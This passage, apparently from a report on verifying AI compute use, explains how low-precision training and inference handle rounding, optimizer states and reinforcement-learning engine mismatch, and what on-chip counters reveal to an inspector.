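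The table shows how many steps a weight near 0.02 needs to reach the next representable value, assuming that every step is as large as the learning rate, all steps point the same way, and the program adds them up exactly. A learning rate of 0.000003 is typical of reinforcement learning. The higher rate, 0.0001, is the peak rate *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) used to pretrain a model with a billion weights.

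| Format | Half the gap near 0.02 | Steps at 0.000003 | Steps at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000000001 | 1 | 1 |
| BF16 | 0.00006 | 21 | 1 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 0.001 | 326 | 10 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 0.004 | 1,303 | 40 |

(The FP8 and FP4 rows assume a scale factor that is a power of two.)

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many updates are too small to change the BF16 copy of a model's weights. They used reinforcement learning with FP32 master weights to train five language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems. About 99% of the BF16 weights were the same after each step as before it, although about 99% of the gradients were non-zero. Between copies eight steps apart, more than 98% were still the same. The models still learned because they had FP32 master weights.

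To make small updates count, a program can do one of three things:

- keep a finer copy of the weight, as with master weights;
- store the rounding error and add it back later;
- round at random, so that the weight moves by the right amount on average.

The master weights don't have to be in FP32. They only need a format whose representable values are close enough together that updates aren't rounded away, so developers can save some memory by using fewer bits.

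### Storing the rounding error

A BF16 weight repeats information that its FP32 master weight already contains. Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FlashOptim*, therefore keep the BF16 weight $\theta'$ and add an eight-bit whole number $\rho$ that records how far the exact value $\theta$ is from it:

$$\rho = \mathrm{round}\!\left(127 \times \frac{\theta - \theta'}{\text{half the gap at } \theta'}\right)$$

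The rounding error is at most half a gap, so the program can use all eight bits for that small interval. In the earlier example, the weight should move from 1 to 1.001, but its BF16 part stays at 1. The error of 0.001 is about a quarter of the half-gap, 0.0039, so the program stores 33 and rebuilds the weight at the next step as 1.001015.

This amounts to a 24-bit master weight stored in two pieces. Combined with 8-bit optimizer states and BF16 gradients, it reduces the memory for training with Adam from 16 bytes per weight to 7. A model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.265 after 10 billion tokens, compared with 3.263 for the standard method. When Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the difference in scores from the standard method was also within the noise.

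Nikdan and colleagues do without a separate store for the error. They add it to the optimizer's running average of gradients, called the *momentum*. In the version for a simple optimizer with momentum $m$, the rule is

$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{1}{\eta}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)e$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ is the share of the momentum that carries over to the next step, and $e$ is the part of the new weight that rounding removed. With $\eta$ = 0.001, $\beta$ = 0.9 and a lost update of 0.001, the momentum changes by −0.111. The optimizer subtracts $\eta m$ from the weight, so this adds 0.0001 at the next step, 0.00009 at the one after, and so on. The additions sum to exactly 0.001. If rounding removes them again, the program puts them back into the momentum again.

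So the master weight hasn't really gone. Nikdan and colleagues prove that a particular combination of the low-bit weight and the momentum,

$$\theta = \hat\theta - \frac{\eta\beta}{1-\beta}\,m,$$

moves by an ordinary gradient step each time, with nothing lost to rounding. In effect, the momentum now contains the fine digits of the weight and has to be precise enough to hold them. The method reduces memory from 12 bytes per weight to 9. With one byte for the FP8 weight, that leaves eight for Adam's two running averages, which must therefore still be in FP32.

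Their largest comparison with full figures used a model with 800 million weights and 80 billion tokens:

| Stored weights | Rounding | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, with FP32 master weights | To nearest | 2.5306 |
| FP8, with FP32 master weights | To nearest | 2.5343 |
| FP8 only | To nearest | Diverged |
| FP8 only | Stochastic | 2.9471 |
| FP8, error added to momentum | To nearest | 2.6046 |
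| FP8, error added to momentum | Stochastic | 2.5399 |

The best version without master weights ended with a loss 0.37% higher than the BF16 loss. Nikdan and colleagues also fine-tuned a 16-billion-weight model with INT4 weights. Training diverged when they removed the master weights without compensation, but their method matched the benchmark scores of runs with master weights.

### Rounding at random

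Stochastic rounding works well on its own when the stored weights are in BF16. In a pretraining experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), stochastic rounding brought BF16 weights close to the performance of FP32 weights, even at the smallest batch sizes. Small batches are a demanding test because they mean more updates for the same amount of text, and so more chances for rounding to go wrong.

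Stochastic rounding works much less well in FP8, where the loss in the table above ended 16% higher than with BF16 and master weights. Rounding noise explains at least part of this. When an update $u$ is much smaller than the gap $\Delta$, stochastic rounding occasionally moves the weight by $\Delta$. The variance of each update is about $u\Delta$, so the typical error after $n$ updates is about $\sqrt{n u \Delta}$. The gaps in E4M3 are sixteen times as wide as those in BF16, so the noise is four times as large. Each jump is also large enough to disturb the layer's output.

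### Possible exceptions

Some published methods seem to work without a finer copy of the weights, a stored rounding error or stochastic rounding. *M+Adam* (Liang, Loeschcke and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this among methods that use gradients. Its optimizer adds a second step to Adam's usual one, computed from the gradient with respect to the weight's exponent. This step is meant to move large weights far enough that rounding doesn't erase the change.

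They pretrained models with up to a billion weights, the largest on about 20 billion tokens. The last column converts their perplexities to losses:

| Stored weights | Method | Perplexity | Loss above FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Adam | 14.01 | – |
| BF16 | Adam, rounding to nearest | 15.64 | 4.2% |
| BF16 | Adam, with a stored rounding error | 14.85 | 2.2% |
| BF16 | Adam, stochastic rounding | 14.35 | 0.9% |
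| BF16 | M+Adam | 14.14 | 0.3% |
| FP8 | M+Adam | 16.71 | 6.7% |
| NVFP4 | M+Adam | 17.69 | 8.8% |

With BF16 weights, M+Adam comes very close to FP32. It adds larger updates instead of preserving small ones, and these don't need storing because they change the weight at once. Liang and colleagues describe the extra step as proportional to the weight, but their published algorithm divides the step by the weight's size before multiplying it by the weight. For all but the smallest weights, these cancel, so the step is about the same size for large and small weights. It also uses the latest gradient instead of the running average, which makes it larger and noisier than Adam's step. That may be why BF16 rounding doesn't erase it.

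M+Adam falls well short of FP32 when the weights are stored in FP8 or FP4. Part of the gap comes from multiplying in FP8, which those runs also did. With BF16 weights and FP8 multiplication, M+Adam ended 4.3% above FP32. Other developers lose only about 0.25% by multiplying in FP8, so the setup was probably poor. But storing the weights in four bits as well roughly doubled the gap.

An experiment in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy* (Shang, 2026) challenges the argument more directly. Shang took a trained model with 410 million weights, rounded its weight matrices to FP8 values and continued training for 256 updates. With rounding to nearest, about 99.7% of those weights stayed the same at a typical update. This run had the lowest loss, about 2.421 compared with 2.427 for FP32 weights, although by the core argument it should have done worst. Stochastic rounding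 ended at about 2.447, worse than the 2.434 at the start. The order was the same after 512 updates.

The run used only about 35 million tokens and started from a model that needed little further change. When Shang trained GPT-2-type models from scratch for 10,000 updates, rounding to nearest did worse than FP32, and stochastic rounding recovered about 90% of the difference. Losing small updates therefore does harm when the weights must change a lot, but not necessarily in a brief continuation, so an operator who only wants to fine-tune a model for a short time may not need to store them at all.

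The most complete way to avoid high-precision master weights and optimizer states is to give up gradients. In *evolution strategies*, a program makes many slightly altered copies of a model, tests each one, and moves the weights towards the alterations that did better. This needs only forward passes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a small language model with INT8 weights, no optimizer state and no higher-precision copy of the weights. At each step, the program combines the test results from up to a million altered copies into a 32-bit total for each weight. If the total passes a threshold, the weight moves by one INT8 step. Otherwise the weight stays the same, and the program discards the total.

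Only the INT8 weights carry over to the next step, but the method still resembles stochastic rounding. The alterations are random, so when the evidence is slightly in favour of a higher weight, the total passes the threshold upwards more often than downwards, and the weight moves in the right direction on average.

The resulting model predicts text poorly. It needs 3.40 bits per byte, while a language model with a loss of 2.3 per token, like those in recent FP4 experiments, needs less than one. It does better than a Transformer that Sarkar and colleagues trained with basic gradient descent in FP32, which needs 3.58. Evolution strategies look more practical for fine-tuning. A model with four billion weights averaged 41.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, whether it was fine-tuned with this method or with reinforcement learning. Sarkar and colleagues report that evolution strategies run at up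 to 91% of the speed of pure inference, and a verifier looking for backward passes in such a run would find none.

The core argument holds for long gradient-based training runs with very coarse weights, where every successful method preserves small updates in some form. It is weaker for BF16 weights, short runs and gradient-free methods.

### Low-bit optimizer states

Adam's two running averages take up twice as much memory as FP32 master weights, and developers have been compressing them for longer. An early success was the 8-bit Adam of Dettmers and colleagues (2021), which cut the averages from 8 bytes per weight to 2, according to Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues. *COAT* (2024) used FP8 for both the averages and the multiplications, according to *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Fishman and colleagues trained with quantized averages for a trillion tokens, though they kept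 the master weights in FP32.

The averages can also lose updates to rounding. If the average of squared gradients is 1, the new squared gradient is 2, and $\beta$ is 0.999, the new average should be 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 = 1.001, which BF16 rounds back to 1. Liang and colleagues appear to have kept both averages in BF16 in their BF16 runs, which may be one reason why storing the rounding error of the weights recovered only half of the loss.

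Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BReD*, work out how such errors build up when a program reads, updates and rounds an average at every step. If $e_t$ is the accumulated error and $\epsilon_{t+1}$ the new rounding error, then

$$e_{t+1} = \beta e_t + \epsilon_{t+1}$$

A constant rounding bias $b$ grows to $b/(1-\beta)$, which is $1000b$ when $\beta$ is 0.999. With the same $\beta$, the typical size of random rounding errors grows only about 22-fold.

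This equation also helps explain why running averages tolerate low precision better than weights do. Old errors in an average shrink over time because $\beta$ is below 1. For a weight, $\beta$ equals 1, so the effect of a constant bias grows without limit. According to Nikdan and colleagues, Microsoft's *FP8-LM* (2023) found that its running average of gradients worked in FP8, but storing the weights in FP8 failed in large models.

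Zhan and colleagues reduce both kinds of error with *subtractive dithering*, an old technique from signal processing. The program adds a random offset $r$, between −½ and ½ of a gap, before it rounds a value, and subtracts the same offset when it reads the value back:

$$\hat{x} = \Delta\left(\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta} + r\right) - r\right)$$

For example, with gaps of 1 and an offset of 0.4, the value 2.3 becomes 2.7, rounds to 3, and becomes 2.6 when the offset is subtracted. The result is right on average, and the error is never more than half a gap, whereas stochastic rounding can be wrong by nearly a whole gap. The program generates one offset for each block of numbers from a known seed, so it can regenerate the offset when needed instead of storing it.

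With this method, Zhan and colleagues stored the averages in four bits while pretraining models with up to 3.4 billion weights on 31 billion tokens. Perplexity changed by at most 0.5, and by at most 0.2 when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model. A change of 0.5 is not trivial, since at a perplexity of 15 it would be about 1.2% of the loss. Training also converged with three-bit averages. With the same four-bit format and scales, rounding to nearest or stochastic rounding could make training worse or cause it to diverge.

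Small updates can also round away during inference. Mamba and similar models keep a summary of the text and change it slightly with each token. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) explains that when this summary is stored in few bits, these changes can be lost to rounding, and the summary stops changing. The standard remedy is to keep the rounding error in a 16-bit buffer and add it back before the next write. A stored rounding error is therefore not proof of training by itself, although in inference the buffer belongs to a single request and disappears when the request ends.

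### Full-Stack FP4

Ding and colleagues went furthest in combining these savings. They used NVFP4 for the matrix multiplications in linear layers and also put both of Adam's running averages and parts of attention in four bits.

The average of squared gradients was the hardest to compress. It is never negative, and a few values are much larger than the rest. If a small value rounds to zero, the optimizer divides by a number close to zero and changes the weight by a huge amount. The program therefore takes the square root of each value, subtracts the mean of its group, and spreads the remaining outliers with a Hadamard transform before rounding. In one test, this reduced the relative error from 0.0116 to 0.0053. Leaving out any of the three steps made training unstable for a billion-weight model. The stored average takes about five bits per value, including its scale factors.

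Four of the seven matrix multiplications in attention use FP4, but the other three proved too sensitive and stayed in BF16. Each linear layer has a small BF16 branch for the most important directions in its weight matrix. The master weights are also in BF16, with no FP32 copy. So even in the recipe that quantizes the most parts of training, the stored weights have four times as many bits as the inputs to the main multiplications.

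Ding and colleagues trained a model with three billion weights on 64 billion tokens, simulating the FP4 arithmetic and quantizing every block. Its final loss was 2.286, which is 0.84% higher than the 2.267 reached in BF16. The run ended well before the point at which a similar run by Agrusa and colleagues diverged.

Smaller tests give little idea of how much each part raises the loss. In a model with a billion weights, using FP4 only in the linear layers left the loss 1.40% above BF16. Also storing the optimizer's averages in four bits reduced the gap to 0.98%. Extra rounding should have widened it, so differences of this size may be noise.

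### What has reached production

Most of the evidence for low-bit updates comes from small models:

| Work | Stored weights | Running averages | Pretraining test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues | BF16 and 8-bit error | 8-bit | 124 million weights, 10 billion tokens | Loss 0.06% higher |
| Nikdan and colleagues | FP8 | FP32 | 800 million weights, 80 billion tokens | Loss 0.37% higher |
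| Liang and colleagues | BF16 | BF16 | 1 billion weights, about 20 billion tokens | Loss 0.3% higher |
| Ding and colleagues | BF16 | 4-bit | 3 billion weights, 64 billion tokens | Loss 0.84% higher, with FP4 multiplication |
| Zhan and colleagues | Master weights | 4-bit | 3.4 billion weights, 31 billion tokens | Perplexity within 0.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 had about 200 times as many weights as the largest of these models and trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. Its running averages were in BF16, so at least one frontier developer has been willing to compress them that far. Nikdan and colleagues describe the use of eight-bit averages as very popular.

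The Chinese company Moonshot still kept high-precision master weights for stability when it trained its large model Kimi K2, as Nikdan and colleagues note. DeepSeek and NVIDIA did the same for their models. Developers gain less from removing master weights than from faster multiplications, because they can divide the master weights among thousands of chips. An operator who wanted to hide training might remove them anyway, but would be relying on methods that nobody has shown to work at frontier scale.

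### How long the update takes

The speed of the update depends mainly on how fast the chip can move numbers to and from memory. Take a model with 7 billion weights on one chip that can move 4.8 terabytes per second. These are the bytes that Adam moves for each weight:

| What the chip moves | Conventional | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the gradient | 4 (FP32) | 2 (BF16) |
| Reads the stored weight | 4 (FP32) | 2 (BF16) |
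| Writes the stored weight | 4 | 2 |
| Reads and writes the average of gradients | 8 (FP32) | 2 (8-bit) |
| Reads and writes the average of squared gradients | 8 (FP32) | 2 (8-bit) |
| Writes a BF16 copy for the next forward pass | 2 | – |
| **Total per weight** | **30** | **10** |
| **Total for 7 billion weights** | **210 GB** | **70 GB** |
| **Time at 4.8 TB/s** | **44 ms** | **15 ms** |

The low-precision update needs stochastic rounding, because it stores only BF16 weights. An eight-bit rounding error for each weight would add two bytes and bring the time to 17.5 ms. With four-bit running averages instead of eight-bit ones, the total would be about 8 bytes and 12 ms. FP8 weights with the error in an FP32 momentum would take longer, about 20 bytes and 29 ms with BF16 gradients, because the running averages stay large. (All of these figures leave out the scale factors, which add a little.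 If several chips share the weights, each one takes only a fraction of the time.)

Measured times fall by less than the byte counts suggest, since the chip also has to convert the numbers from one format to another. The method of Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues moves less than half as many bytes as the standard one, but when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the update time only fell from 12.5 to 11.5 milliseconds. When Ding and colleagues timed four blocks of a model on a consumer graphics card, their four-bit running averages cut the update from 10.2 to 7.3 milliseconds, while the whole training step went from 406 to 201 milliseconds. The update's share rose from 2.5% to 3.6% because the rest of the step sped up more.

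Some newer optimizers, such as Muon and its relative Root, also do more computation in each update because they process the momentum with a series of matrix multiplications. In the same test, the Root update took 345 milliseconds in BF16 and 110 in FP4, which was still more than a third of the step. The update would take up a smaller share of a large run, where the chips process many more tokens between updates. With any of these optimizers, the chip still has to read a gradient for every weight it trains and write back the weights that change. Using fewer bits only makes this faster.

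## Where inference uses high precision

An alarm based on high-precision arithmetic is only as good as the second premise, that inference does not use it.

### How operators serve models now

In 2023, van Baalen and colleagues predicted that training and deploying networks in the same FP8 format would probably not catch on. They had small devices in mind, where INT8 was the norm. In data centres, however, some companies now do this, including DeepL. One advantage, according to Perez and colleagues, is that weights from an FP8 training run can be deployed without further quantization.

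Newer models often use four-bit numbers too, but only in some parts. *DeepSeek-V4*, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describe three different mixtures:

| Model | Parts in four bits | Wider parts |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Expert weights, and the part of attention that selects which earlier tokens to read | Key-value cache in FP8, with the values that encode position in BF16 |
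| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Main key-value cache | Cache for the most recent tokens in FP8 |
| *InfiX-V1* | Expert weights | All other components and all activations in BF16 |

The experts hold most of InfiX-V1's weights and cause most of the memory traffic in decoding, so storing them in four bits brings most of the savings. But the activations are in BF16, so the chip normally multiplies in BF16 too, as with the four-bit models that Kurtić and colleagues tested. *MXCode* describes a similar case, *vector quantization*, which replaces each small group of weights with an index into a table of typical groups. Conventional software for this method rebuilds the weights in BF16 for each multiplication, then discards them. So a heavily compressed model can still perform many BF16 operations.

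Some operators have good reasons to serve a whole model in BF16. Their chips may lack FP8 units, as the Ascend 910C does, or they may not want to test a quantized version. The gain from FP8 can also be small. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast H100s generate text in the two formats. FP8 was 10% to 12% faster than BF16 for a model with eight billion weights, and 29% to 33% faster for one with 32 billion weights on two chips. With the larger model spread over four chips, communication took up more of the time and the gain fell to between 7% and 10%.

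The same model can also run in different formats, as with Nemotron 3 Ultra. SemiAnalysis' benchmark page *MI355X* has results for DeepSeek-V4 Pro in both FP4 and FP8 on one type of AMD chip. A verifier therefore can't work out the expected format from the model's name alone.

### Wide formats inside low-bit inference

Even a model with low-bit weights and activations uses wider formats for some of its arithmetic. In both training and inference, these formats hold the running sums in matrix multiplication. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, normally keeps these sums in FP32 when it multiplies 16-bit matrices, according to its documentation. Perez and colleagues explain that FP8 multiplication also needs wider sums, because E4M3 has too little range to hold the totals and E5M2 has too little precision.

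Inference software also keeps the values most sensitive to rounding in higher precision. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026), a method for reading a four-bit key-value cache, leaves a few "sink" tokens in BF16. These tokens, usually at the start of a text, receive a lot of attention from later ones. DeepSeek-V4 used FP32 for the scores that determine which earlier tokens to read, until DeepSeek reduced them to BF16 in post-training. The change doubled the speed of the selection step, which still found 99.7% of the right cache entries.

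A data centre that does many large FP32 matrix multiplications is probably not just serving a language model. Qi and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-weight model in BF16, FP16 and FP32 on two sets of competition mathematics problems. With long answers, it scored 62.4%, 63.1% and 62.4% on one set and 29.9%, 30.9% and 28.4% on the other, so FP32 brought no clear benefit. In a later experiment, FP32 inference was nearly three times slower than 16-bit inference. Current training recipes don't need FP32 multiplication either, so the data centre may be doing scientific computing.

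### Techniques shared with low-bit training

The Hadamard transform in NVIDIA's FP4 training recipe also has a use in inference. Wang and colleagues cite *QuaRot*, a method for four-bit inference that rotates a finished model to remove outliers, and *SpinQuant*, which learns the rotations. For a Hadamard matrix $H$ with $HH^{\top} = I$,

$$XW = (XH)(H^{\top}W)$$

so rotating both the activations and the weights leaves their product unchanged. Take the activations (8, 1, 0, −1) and a column of weights (1, 2, 0, 1), whose product is 8 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 9. The four-number transform from NVIDIA's recipe turns them into (4, 4, 5, 3) and (2, −1, 1, 0), and the product is 8 − 4 + 5 + 0 = 9.

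Weights don't change during inference, so a developer can rotate them once before release. The developer can sometimes also build the rotation of the activations into the previous layer's weights. Otherwise the chip has to rotate the activations as it runs, which makes Hadamard transforms part of normal serving. A rotation of gradients would be evidence of training, but a verifier would have to know that the numbers were gradients.

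Block scaling doesn't distinguish training from inference either. Weights can be quantized in advance, but a server has to quantize activations and new cache entries as it produces them. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each group of 16 values in the main cache shares an E4M3 scale, as in NVFP4. DeepSeek could leave out NVFP4's tensor-wide scale because normalisation keeps each cached value below about √512 ≈ 22.6, well within the block format's maximum of 448 × 6 = 2,688. The chip converts the values back to a wider format before attention, so the four-bit cache saves memory but doesn't speed up the multiplications.

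*BitDecoding-FP4* also quantizes the attention probabilities while the model generates text. With NVFP4, the E4M3 scales for these probabilities can underflow, so the method rescales the probabilities first. Loss scaling protects small gradients in FP16 training in much the same way.

### Two engines for one model

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training in one job, often on the same chips. The model generates answers, called *rollouts*, and scoring them may require forward passes through other models. When Xi and colleagues allowed answers of more than about 8,000 tokens, the rollouts took over 70% of the total time, so most of the chip time in such a run goes to inference.

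The program that generates the rollouts and the one that computes the gradients, usually called *engines*, have the same weights but divide up the sums differently. Because of rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Small differences like this accumulate across the layers and produce the mismatch in probabilities that Qi and colleagues studied.

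This matters because the update is supposed to use answers drawn from the model that it is changing. If $\mu$ is the rollout engine's probability for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the training engine's, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

with one factor for each token. Suppose that each factor is off by 0.1% and the answer has 8,000 tokens. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and the ratio is typically off by about 9%. If they all go in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 3,000.

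In theory, the program can correct for the mismatch by multiplying each answer's effect on the weights by this ratio. But a few answers with very large ratios can dominate the update, so developers cap the ratio or apply the correction token by token, which introduces some bias. Qi and colleagues estimate that common versions of the correction add about 25% to the compute needed for training.

They designed a test to show whether precision itself is the cause. For each problem in a mathematics dataset, they had the 1.5-billion-weight model write 40 answers, and they kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. All of these problems were within the model's reach, so a reliable method should get close to 100% on them. They ran most of the methods in two different software frameworks:

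| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| Correction for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| Correction for each whole answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Simple correction for each whole answer | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16 in both engines, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller. The FP16 model also did better on new problems, scoring 39% on a competition test, compared with 34% for the best BF16 method. Qi and colleagues found similar improvements in a model with 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They did not test the largest models, where they thought FP16's narrow range might cause overflows.

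They also varied the precision of the two engines separately. With BF16 training, each increase in rollout precision kept training stable for longer, and with FP32 rollouts it never collapsed. In this case a developer could want *inference* to be more precise than training, although FP32 is too slow to be practical for large runs.

### An FP32 output layer and identical sums

A less computationally demanding option is to use FP32 only in the output layer, as the Chinese company MiniMax did for its M1 model. This layer computes a score for every possible next token, and the probabilities depend on the exponentials of the scores. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a score by up to 0.0625. That changes a token's odds by up to about 6%, since e^0.0625 ≈ 1.06. FP32 almost eliminates this error, but the layer's inputs still differ between the two engines. Qi and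 colleagues, citing earlier experiments, say that an FP32 output layer was not enough to prevent collapse.

Another remedy is *batch-invariant* software, which always adds up the numbers for a token in the same order, so the result is the same down to the last bit. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and without such software it may split up a sum differently for a large batch than for a small one. The same prompt can then get slightly different results depending on how busy the server is.

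Qi and colleagues describe an early version of this approach as slow, and it couldn't remove the mismatch by itself because the training engine might still add numbers in a different order. DeepSeek has since addressed both problems for DeepSeek-V4 with batch-invariant software meant to give bit-for-bit agreement between pretraining, post-training and inference. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's standard multiplication library and mostly stopped using a common method of splitting long sums, but it reports little loss of speed.

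NVIDIA's library now has an experimental batch-invariant mode, cited in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), a paper on bitwise-consistent reinforcement learning. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have similar options, both cited in *Vosti* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference. None of these modes requires a particular number format, but they bring the arithmetic of the two engines closer together.

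### The same low-bit format on both sides

Because rollouts take so much of the time, many developers generate them in FP8 and train in BF16. Xi and colleagues list four widely used frameworks that do this. The difference in precision gives a verifier a useful way to distinguish the two phases, but it also increases the numerical mismatch between them. One model that Xi and colleagues trained with answers of up to 16,000 tokens collapsed after only 20 steps.

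Their solution is to use FP8 for the matrix multiplications on both sides. Every format and scaling rule in inference also appears in the forward pass of training. Training adds only the backward pass and the master weights. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Model and longest answer | BF16 on both sides | FP8 rollouts, BF16 training | FP8 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
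| Qwen2.5 7B, 8,000 tokens | 56.9 | Did not converge | 55.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, 8,000 tokens | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 16,000 tokens | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, 16,000 tokens | 64.0 | Did not converge | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, 16,000 tokens, harder problems | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

A complete training step for an eight-billion-weight model was 16% faster than in BF16.

In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. Qwen3 8B scored 58.2 on average with FP8 rollouts and BF16 training, about the same as the 57.6 it scored with BF16 throughout. With FP8 for both rollouts and training, it scored between 46.1 and 54.1, depending on how many numbers shared a scale factor.

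Chen and colleagues traced the problem to a safety limit in the training method. For a token in a bad answer, the program stops reducing the probability once it has fallen by more than about 20% from its old value. In all-FP8 training, both the old and new probabilities contain rounding errors, and their ratio had 1.7 to 2.9 times the error of a single probability. The ratio often crossed the limit too soon, so the program stopped correcting garbled answers, which then became more common. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adjusting the limits every 20 steps, using BF16 forward passes as a reference. The scores rose to between 55.9 and 58.6.

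The two teams probably disagree because Chen and colleagues corrected for the mismatch in every run, while Xi and colleagues appear to have left the correction out of their mixed-format runs. *FP8-RL* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that FP8 rollouts were up to 44% faster and that learning was comparable to BF16 with a standard correction. So developers don't have to match the formats, but matching them reduces the mismatch at its source and speeds up the training phase.

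More recent work applies the same idea to block-scaled formats. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) found that the most consistent of the low-precision setups it compared was the one in which both engines rounded to the same set of values. The rollout engine received weights that were byte-for-byte identical to the training engine's. *miniTE* (2026) uses NVFP4 weights and activations in the forward pass of training and lets the developer choose the precision of the backward pass separately. On a 30-billion-weight model, its average score was close to BF16's, and training was 1.39 times as fast. Each setup was run only once, so the score comparison is uncertain.

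InfiX-V1's developers generate rollouts with MXFP4 expert weights, and they round the weights to the same values in training so that the training and inference engines produce more similar results.

### What this means for false alarms

BF16 arithmetic in a data centre that declares only inference could come from older chips, a small model for which FP8 saves little, or a four-bit model with BF16 activations. Even a fairly small amount of such work would make an alarm based on BF16 unreliable. Suppose again that 5% of chip-hours are training and that 95% of those hours show high precision. If a fifth of the other hours also show it, training sets off the alarm in 4.75% of all hours and other work sets it off in 19%, so four out of five alarms are false.

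A verifier could reduce false alarms by asking which model, chips and software the operator uses, and checking whether they explain the BF16 arithmetic. But an operator who wants to hide BF16 training could serve a model that also needs BF16.

Developers may also use the same formats for training and inference because this can make reinforcement learning more stable. They can either raise the precision of both to FP16 or lower it to FP8 or FP4. A verifier therefore can't treat matching formats as a sign of concealment.

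## What an inspector can measure of numerical precision

A verifier can look for differences in precision using counters on the chips that record which arithmetic units are busy, but the operator controls the software that reads the counters. A power meter outside the chips is harder to tamper with, but it measures only energy. A verifier can also rerun part of the work on trusted chips if the operator declares what the work was.

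### Counters on the chip

NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centres, DCGM, reports how much of the time each kind of arithmetic unit is active. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists one reading for all tensor-core activity and others for four families of tensor-core instructions. According to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, one family handles FP16 and BF16, one handles INT8, and the other two handle wider formats. Separate readings cover FP64 (double precision), FP32 and FP16 arithmetic outside the tensor cores.

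NVIDIA's list has no reading for FP8 or FP4. The Kempner Institute lists one for FP8, with the note "if available", but NVIDIA's own list is probably the better guide to what its software supports. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, which documents a related interface, has the same four families.

An inspector might still find low-bit work by subtraction. If the tensor cores are active 80% of the time and the four families account for only 10% of the time, the other 70% could be FP8 or FP4. This works only if the chip doesn't count FP8 under one of the four families, which is unclear from the list. Subtraction also wouldn't distinguish FP8 from FP4.

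NVIDIA's tuning tool, Nsight Compute, gives more detail. *Tensor Core Flops*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists the tool's counters for the chip in the RTX 3090. They count tensor-core operations by the format of the inputs and, in some cases, of the result, so BF16 inputs with FP32 sums have their own counter. That chip has no FP8 or FP4 units, so the list doesn't show whether newer chips have counters for those formats. AMD's profiler also counts BF16 matrix operations, according to AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, though not all such counts are available on every chip.

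An inspector could use Nsight Compute on a short sample of work, but it is too disruptive to run across a whole data centre for months. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, it normally makes the chip run its small programs, called *kernels*, one at a time, and may repeat a kernel several times to collect all the counts.

### Forward and backward multiplications look alike

Even a perfect count of operations by format would not separate the forward pass from the backward pass. Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, and the chip processes 4,096 tokens. The forward multiplication takes

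$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8{,}192 \times 8{,}192 \approx 550 \text{ billion operations.}$$

Dgrad and Wgrad each take as many operations as the forward pass. If all three have FP8 inputs, a training step adds 1.65 trillion FP8 operations to the count, the same as a forward pass on 12,288 tokens. The chip processes gradients like any other array of numbers, so this count doesn't distinguish the two.

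Older FP8 recipes used E5M2 only for gradients, so a counter that distinguished E5M2 from E4M3 would have identified the backward pass. DeepSeek-V3 and NVIDIA's MXFP8 recipe use E4M3 throughout, so this method would not work on them.

The weight update runs largely on the ordinary FP32 units, but it is hard to detect in DCGM's readings. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the FP32 reading also covers integer arithmetic. Each reading is an average over one second by default, or a tenth of a second at the shortest, and doesn't identify the kernel that caused the activity. In the earlier example of a model with 7 billion weights on one chip, the conventional update took 44 milliseconds. Even if it kept the FP32 units fully busy, it would add only 4.4 percentage points to a one-second average. Inference also uses these units, for normalisation among other things.

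### Who controls the readings

Reading the counters requires administrator rights on the machine. An administrator can also pause them, and NVIDIA's monitoring software, DCGM, then returns blank values. An honest operator might do this to run tuning tools, which need the same counters as DCGM, so a gap in the record is suspicious but doesn't prove cheating.

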